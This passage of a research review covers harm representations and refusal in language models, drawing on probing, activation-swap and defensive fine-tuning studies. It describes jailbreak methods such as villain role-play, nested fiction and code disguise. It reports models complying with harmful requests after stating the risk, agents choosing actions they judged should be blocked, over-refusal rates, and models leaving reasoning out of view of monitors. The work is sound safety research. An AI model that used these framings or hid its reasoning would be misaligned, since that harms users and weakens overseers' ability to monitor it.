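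On advice, the forecast alone often confuses firm but acceptable guidance with harmful guidance. It was trained to detect harm but was evidently tracking something broader, which is also the concern with the harm direction in *HARC*. Adding the part trained on matched prompts raised both scores by only about 0.015, although it was added last, so there was less left for it to explain. Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt can also still differ in tone and content.

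Zhang and colleagues instead inserted the assistant-start tokens again in the middle of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for harmful and benign answers overlapped at the answer's own latest token, and the overlap grew as the answer went on. The activations separated cleanly at the inserted tokens, and probes on those tokens were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families.

The inserted tokens also changed models' behavior. On AdvBench requests, Gemma 2 9B stopped and refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer in only 0.4% of cases without the inserted tokens, but in 90.8% with them. The model's refusal mechanism could evidently use what was already in the text if it started from the right position.

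Their probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of answers to XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so it isn't just reacting to such words in the request. XSTest doesn't test the harder case, where two detailed answers cover the same dangerous subject and only one is harmful.

The poor separation at the latest token suggests that the model produces the harm assessment only when it processes the inserted tokens, not during ordinary writing. *HARC* found clear separation at ordinary answer tokens, which seems to conflict with this, but its harmful and benign answers came from very different prompts, and its main plot used the peak token.

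In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer to a harmful answer. So they interrupted answers with the opening words of a disclaimer and measured how likely the model was to complete it by calling the text illegal and unethical. In unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, this test distinguished harmful from benign answers much better when run during the answer than when run only at the end.

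They believe the pull towards fluent continuation overrides the model's awareness of harm. This fits the competition between refusal and grammar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they did not test the explanation by varying that pull. A model could also predict such a disclaimer after a text about crime because it has learned which sentences usually follow others, without treating its own answer as wrong.

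### Predicting a harmful answer from its first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations just after the first token of an answer to predict whether the finished answer would be harmful. Three language models judged each finished answer, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. They report F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across five datasets, the classifier scored between 64 and 79 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 72 and 83 on Qwen3 8B. A text classifier that read the first ten tokens of the answer scored between 38 and 56 on Llama, so the activations contain much information that isn't in the opening words.

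But the prompts came from collections of harmful, toxic and jailbreak requests, so a harmful answer mostly means that the model complied. The classifier may be detecting only that the model is about to comply, which would not require a signal that the request is harmful. Its performance also depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, average scores fell to between 42 and 59 in Llama and between 59 and 72 in Qwen3.

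The same classifier did worse on activations from just before the first token. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the first token adds information, but they did not retrain the classifier for the earlier position, so it may have been a poor fit there.

The intervention had a modest effect. Editing the activations away from predicted harm reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%, but a random edit reduced it to 74.4%. About half of the reduction can therefore be explained without reference to harm.

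The monitor in *AERIC* also raises alarms very early. Its threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of safe examples in separate data. On 320 direct harmful requests to Qwen3 8B, it raised an alarm within the first eight tokens of the answer for 57.5% and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. Most of these alarms probably reflect the request, which the model had already read in full. If the monitor were mainly detecting harm as the answer developed, more alarms should have come later. The percentages include alarms whether or not the answer turned out to be harmful.

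### Answer positions that contain no text yet

Diffusion language models let researchers measure activations at the answer's positions before those positions contain any words. These models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right, and every position can use information from every other. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on activations averaged over the prompt and another on activations averaged over the masked answer. The table gives results for LLaDA 8B, in percent. The first three rows show how often an attack still produced a harmful answer, and the last shows how often the system refused harmless XSTest prompts.

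| Test | No detector | Prompt classifier | Answer classifier | Scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Request nested in a harmless-looking context | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Attack specific to diffusion models | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 12.2 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 15.6 |

The extra refusals of harmless prompts suggest that the answer classifier partly responds to the topic of the prompt, which the masked positions have access to. It can't be responding to the topic of the answer text, because none has been written yet. The two classifiers catch different attacks, so a harmful request can leave a trace in one place but not the other.

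The results for rewritten requests are nearly the reverse of those in *HARC*, where the harm signal was missing at the end of the prompt but strong during the answer. Here, the prompt classifier detects almost every rewritten request, while the answer classifier misses about three in ten. The models work differently, and averaging over a whole prompt may preserve a signal that has faded by the last token. The contrast could also mean that the strong signal in *HARC* depends on the harmful words already in the answer, as it would if the direction tracked topic.

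Nesting a request in another context is the closest of these attacks to fiction, and both classifiers had trouble with it. In another diffusion model, Dream 7B, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time with the prompt classifier and 100% with the answer classifier. Some framings may leave little for a simple classifier of either kind to detect.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

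Chua and colleagues also tried to make harm signals lead to refusal by fine-tuning the models. For a harmful prompt, the training minimises

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine between the activations and the corresponding direction, and $m$ is 0.5. The loss stops falling once both cosines reach 0.5. For harmless prompts, the training pushes both down to zero or below. It does the same with the two directions in the answer. Further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its other replies close to the original model's.

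The attack score in the table is GPT-4o's average rating of how harmful the answers were, rescaled to 0–1, and is not the share of attacks that succeeded. It averages the results for attacks using rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code disguise. The other columns show the percentage of prompts in two test sets that the models refused needlessly.

| Model | Attack score, before and after | XSTest refusals, before and after | CoCoNot refusals, before and after |
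|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430, 0.092 | 10.9, 3.5 | 7.4, 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632, 0.133 | 9.1, 2.6 | 9.4, 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618, 0.064 | 4.8, 6.5 | 2.0, 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523, 0.148 | 0.4, 3.5 | 2.7, 14.8 |

The training reduced the score by a factor of 4.67 in the smaller Llama model and 4.75 in the smaller Qwen model, mostly without increasing needless refusals. In the larger models, needless refusals rose on both test sets, and Qwen's rose more than fivefold on CoCoNot. Chua and colleagues describe these rates as close to the original ones, which understates the increase in the larger Qwen model.

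The score for nested fiction fell to 0.010 in both smaller models, from 0.245 in Llama and 0.637 in Qwen. The score for code disguise fell much less, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This would be expected if the method can only strengthen an existing signal. The researchers did not test the training against the persona attack, which gave the clearest example of harm without refusal. They also did not measure the harm signal under nested fiction, so we can't tell from the large improvement there how fiction had worked.

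Ordinary refusal training accounts for a good part of the gain. The next table gives the average attack score for the same attacks, except nested fiction, with different parts of the training included.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusals, with other replies kept close to the original | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus the prompt directions | 0.120 | 0.147 |
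| The same, plus the answer directions | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| The same, plus both pairs of directions | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Refusal training without any directions achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The directions helped, but using both pairs made the models no more robust than using the better pair alone. The answer directions should have helped most against code disguise, since its harm signal appears only during the answer. Against that disguise, they did better than the prompt directions in Llama (0.220 versus 0.270) but worse in Qwen (0.330 versus 0.270).

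The loss also doesn't make refusal depend on harm. It adds two separate penalties, so training raises both signals for prompts labeled harmful. A model could satisfy it by refusing anything that resembles the training prompts. After training, the harm and refusal directions are closer together in the trained layers, and measuring along one is less reliable for telling whether the other is present.

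Training with the same loss on two unrelated directions would show whether these particular directions matter. To find out whether recognising harm now causes the refusals, researchers would have to remove the harm signal while the trained model handles a framed request, leave the refusal direction unchanged and see whether the model answers.

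## Whether the decision to refuse uses what the model knows about harm

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a role-play, that reasoning may include a statement that the request is dangerous, followed by an argument for answering it anyway. Because the written reasoning may not drive the answer, it can suggest but not establish that the model recognised the harm and complied anyway. Researchers can instead swap activations between harmful and harmless requests and measure how much the model's tendency to refuse changes.

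### What models write when they play a villain

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, built a benchmark of role-play requests called MD-Trace. They took 80 characters from an existing dataset, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited the character, and a language model rewrote each task as a scene for that character, keeping its harmful goal. These scenes are closer to ordinary fiction than the workplace personas that Chowdhury and colleagues used.

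The benchmark's initials stand for moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people do harm without feeling they have acted badly. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, give it a milder name or blame the victim. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for eight such patterns in the models' reasoning, and for any acknowledgement that the request was harmful, illegal or against policy. They don't claim that the models have psychological states.

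The table gives their results, in percent, for villains in the four models whose reasoning they could read. The last column gives the possible range for the share of harmful answers that followed an acknowledged risk, calculated from the two columns before it. For example, if Qwen3 32B complied in 86 of 100 cases and acknowledged a risk in 66, it must have done both in at least 52.

| Model | Argued for staying in character | Acknowledged a risk | Complied | Harmful answers after an acknowledged risk |
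|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 92.0 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 60–77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9 | 63.6 | 83.8 | 57–76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 38–74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.2 | 92.9 | 4.0 | 0–100 |

So three of the models often complied after writing that the request was harmful. Qin and colleagues state that 92% of successful villain jailbreaks contain a moral justification after the model has identified harm, but none of these three models acknowledged a risk often enough for that to be true of it. The figure may come from Qwen3 32B's results, because it matches the share of all that model's villain cases that contained a justification, with or without an acknowledged risk.

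GPT-OSS 20B acknowledged a risk most often and complied least, so recognising harm doesn't generally lead to compliance, even in role-play. It also usually stopped playing the character.

The label "moral justification" is also misleading. Bandura used it for presenting harm as serving a moral purpose, but Qin and colleagues apply it to any argument that the model must comply to stay true to its character. A model simply following the instruction to play a role would write that argument too. The argument most specific to fiction, that the harm doesn't matter because the scene isn't real, appeared in only 1% to 8% of the villain cases.

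### The character matters more than the scene

Role-play made the models safer when the character was good. Qwen3 32B complied with 57.9% of the tasks when it had no character to play, 16.0% when it played a paragon, 27.0% as a flawed but good character, 83.7% as an egoist and 86.0% as a villain. Without a character, it complied with 60% of the tasks used for paragons and 60% of those used for villains, so the two sets were equally difficult. Because it already complied with so many tasks without role-play, much of its compliance as a villain can't be due to role-play reversing a refusal.

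Most of the villain effect came from the character alone. Giving Qwen3 32B a villain to play, without rewriting the task as a scene, raised compliance by 32 percentage points, and adding the scene then lowered it by 4. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the character raised compliance by 29 points and the scene raised it by another 9. A professional persona alone had only a small effect in the controlled role-play tests. This could be because a villain, unlike most professionals, has a reason to do harm, but the models and tasks also differed.

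A model's compliance can vary with the character even when it writes no justification. Llama 3.1 70B produced no visible reasoning, yet its compliance was 41 points higher with egoists than with flawed but good characters. The difference was 57 points in Qwen3 32B.

### Training a model to reject the justification

Qin and colleagues propose MD-Shield, a defence that trains a model to notice how its character is influencing it, check whether the request could cause real harm and refuse without leaving the role. For example, a model playing a thief might turn down a job out of professional pride. The model should still answer requests that are harmful only within the story, such as one for a magic spell. GPT-4 rewrote harmful answers into 180 training examples of this kind, and the researchers mixed in ordinary role-play so that the model would keep its general ability.

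The table compares Qwen3 8B before this training, Qwen3 8B after it, and RealSafe-R1, a model trained on 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety. Each entry is the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The figures in brackets are scores for staying in character, where 1 is best.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | With MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Trace, new cases | 25.8 (0.95) | 8.6 (0.98) | 5.0 (0.93) |
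| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8 (0.97) | 4.4 (0.94) | 3.3 (0.94) |
| Other role-play | 6.6 (0.92) | 2.3 (0.91) | 5.2 (0.70) |
| Persuasion | 40.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 14.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

MD-Shield works well given how few examples it uses, but RealSafe-R1 was safer on four of the five tests. MD-Shield's main advantage is that the model stays in character. MD-Shield's success doesn't show that the justifications had caused the compliance, because Qin and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same refusals without the reasoning about justification. With another defence, which only inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, 33.0% of attacks on new cases succeeded, more than without it.

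### Asking for a verdict

Qin and colleagues' method depends on what a model happens to write. It is more direct to ask the model whether a request is harmful and compare its answer with what it does when given only the request. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Prefix Probing*, using eight open models and five datasets of harmful and harmless text.

In one condition, they asked each model for a verdict. In the other, they gave it the text and measured how likely it was to begin with words of refusal rather than agreement. If $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $\ell_{\text{agr}}(x)$ are the average log-probabilities of a set of refusing and agreeing openings after prompt $x$, the score is

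$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell_{\text{agr}}(x)$$

and a prompt counts as harmful if $s(x)$ is above a threshold. The verdicts had F1 scores of 82.9 to 86.7. The openings did about as well in the six Llama, Phi and Qwen2.5 models, never falling more than 2.4 points behind. In Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can reason before answering, they were 5.7 and 7.3 points worse.

On ordinary prompts, the start of a model's reply contains almost as much information about harm as its stated verdict. The model can still agree to a request it would call harmful, because a harmful prompt can raise the probability of refusal without making refusal more likely than agreement. Yang and colleagues also searched for the openings that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They did not compare verdicts with complete answers or test fictional framing separately.

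*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that models clearly identified a harm but still gave at least moderately harmful guidance in 4% of cases on trafficking and 79% of cases on surveillance. Surveillance includes monitoring at work, where people disagree about what a model should refuse, so some of the difference between the two topics may reflect what developers chose to allow.

The results are much more consistent when the model gives its verdict just before it acts. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested requests to perform harmless tasks on harmful text. When the prompt told models to check the text for safety first, harmful responses became much rarer, and in every model the verdict matched the action more than 93.5% of the time. Without that instruction, the models often did the task, perhaps because they had never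 assessed the text. Models may therefore need to be prompted to judge the text before that judgement can affect what they do.

### A verdict that barely affects the action

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model can judge an action unacceptable and still prefer it. They gave three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters simulated office tasks in which one available action broke a stated policy. They asked each model either to judge that action by answering "ALLOW" or "BLOCK", or to choose what to do next.

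A probe trained on activations from the judging task could still tell permitted from forbidden actions in activations from the choosing task. It ranked 76% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The information was therefore available when the model chose. But an edit that pushed the verdict towards "BLOCK" affected the choice at most 3.6% as much as an equally strong edit designed to change the choice.

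The written verdict seems to affect the model's later choice more than the internal state that produced it. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the activations just before the verdict with those from a version of the task with a different policy. The later choice hardly changed when they held the written verdict fixed. When they let the verdict change in Mistral, the choice shifted strongly if the verdict flipped between "ALLOW" and "BLOCK". This may be why asking for a safety check first works so well, since the verdict then becomes part of the text the model continues from.

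These tasks involve breaking office policies rather than giving dangerous help, and they don't use a story or persona. They show that a model can have the relevant information but make little use of it when it acts. This is also the proposed explanation for the weaker contrast at the assistant-start tokens under role-play.

### How far written reasoning shows what a model recognised

A model's reasoning may describe a decision it has already made for other reasons. Qin and colleagues tried to rule this out by having a judge predict from the reasoning alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, which they take as a sign that the reasoning contains information relevant to the decision and isn't just an explanation after the fact. But the prediction would also succeed if the model had decided to comply before it began reasoning, because its reasoning would still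 point towards compliance.

It is also unclear what an acknowledged risk means. Qin and colleagues checked the judge's labels for compliance and justifications against human ones, but reported no such check for acknowledged risk. Models trained on text about safety could also mention risk automatically, as they might add a disclaimer to a harmful answer. What models say about their own conduct can be plainly wrong. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that researchers had altered to comply with harmful requests, and found that these models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse.

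The problem is growing as models improve. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

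One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down its working, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models become more capable.

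For framed requests, this mainly undermines the inference that a model didn't notice harm because it didn't mention it. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything can presumably also notice that a request is dangerous without saying so. The findings do less to weaken the results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which are older and weaker models. But even when those models acknowledge a risk, that is better evidence that they could describe the harm than that the harm affected their decision.

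### Swapping activations between matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between pairs of requests to find out what information OLMo-3 7B's decision to refuse depends on. The requests in each of the 42 pairs were similar on the surface but differed in harm, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with managing it honestly. Swapping activations between the two should make the model more or less inclined to refuse, and swapping only part of the activations can show which part is responsible.

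The parts in question were directions that separate moral from neutral text, ordered by how much of the difference they capture. Reblitz-Richardson swapped the first $k$ of them and measured the effect on two scores, one for refusal and one for moral judgment, at the formatting token just before the answer. For either score $r$, the transfer is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when only } k \text{ moral directions are swapped}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when everything is swapped}}$$

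In a related test on the first 23 pairs, for example, a full swap changed the refusal score by −0.0833. Swapping only a set of three moral directions changed it by −0.0282, a transfer of 0.34. For judgment, the full swap produced a change of 0.0459 and the three-direction swap a change of 0.0237, a transfer of 0.52. The next table gives the main results, with all 42 pairs for refusal.

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment |
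|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping more moral directions keeps increasing the effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levels off after three directions. It stays near 0.33, which is the transfer from swapping a single harm direction. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm cue and not on most of the moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong.

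### How strong the OLMo-3 result is

The difference between refusal and judgment is less certain than it looks in the table. The only confidence interval computed for such a difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off appeared in the original 23 pairs, but the 19 added later gave an unclear result on their own. The judgment figures come from pairs common to both runs, so the second run didn't retest them.

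The harm cue explains only part of refusal. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduces only about a third of the effect of a full swap, and about three quarters of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. The rest could come partly from harm that the model represents in other ways and partly from the wording of the request. The experiment distinguishes refusal from moral judgment more clearly than it identifies everything refusal depends on.

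It also measures an internal score rather than refusals. In a series of similarly worded requests with steadily worse intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most serious ones, so there were few refusals to change. In a separate test that did measure refusals, removing the direction for moral judgment at one layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions left them at 62%. If the refusals had depended on the model's moral judgment of the requests, they should have fallen. Reblitz-Richardson does not settle why they rose.

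The harm cue reaches the decision through many components. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the measured contribution to refusal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten simply copied information about harm. In the Llama role-play test, by contrast, replacing three heads restored most refusals, but that test identified the heads that carried the effect of a scenario rather than those that ordinarily support refusal.

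### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same swaps gave different results in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, measured at layer 12, the moral directions transferred at 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgment, while the harm direction alone reached only 0.59. Refusal in this model therefore seems to draw on moral content much more broadly. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas judgment barely changed in OLMo-3.

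The decision to refuse also appears to form earlier in Llama. Swapping harmful content out worked in earlier layers but had no clear effect at layer 16, where swapping it in still pushed the model towards refusal. This fits the role-play tests on the same model, in which the edits that restored refusal worked best before layer 16.

In Qwen2.5 7B, transfer to refusal was 0.54, above the 0.38 from the harm direction alone, so the model's refusals use more than that direction. But 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgment does.

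For GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports no swap results, only a correlation between the model's refusal and harm directions. In a separate test, the model refused all seven harmless requests when the researcher inserted reasoning that the request would contribute to harm. With inserted reasoning that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied with six of ten requests it had always refused, and with five of the ten when the test was repeated.

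This is causal evidence that written reasoning can determine whether a model refuses, which the prediction test by Qin and colleagues couldn't provide. But it comes from very few requests, and the model didn't write the reasoning itself. When the same model wrote its own reasoning as a villain, it acknowledged a risk in nearly every case and complied in only 4%, so role-play rarely led it to argue itself out of refusing.

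### What the swaps imply for fiction

Reblitz-Richardson did not put any of the paired requests inside a story, role or hypothetical. Short fables were one of three sources for the original moral directions, so OLMo-3 does represent moral content in narratives. This doesn't show that it also registers harm in a request placed inside a narrative.

If refusal depends on a narrow cue, a story could stop the model refusing just by weakening that cue. The model could still classify the act as wrong, and might even write a character who condemns it, while explaining how to do it. Rewriting the request as a story might also remove other features that refusal depends on, such as the form of a direct request, since other experiments found that grammar alone can change whether a model refuses. To test these two predictions, researchers could place the harmful and harmless request of each pair in the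 same story and repeat the swaps, to see whether the harm cue is weaker there or has less effect on refusal.

A model whose refusals draw on broader moral content is not necessarily harder to mislead. Of the models tested with swaps, Llama 3.1 8B has refusals that draw on the broadest moral content, but role-play still eliminated nearly all of them in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues.
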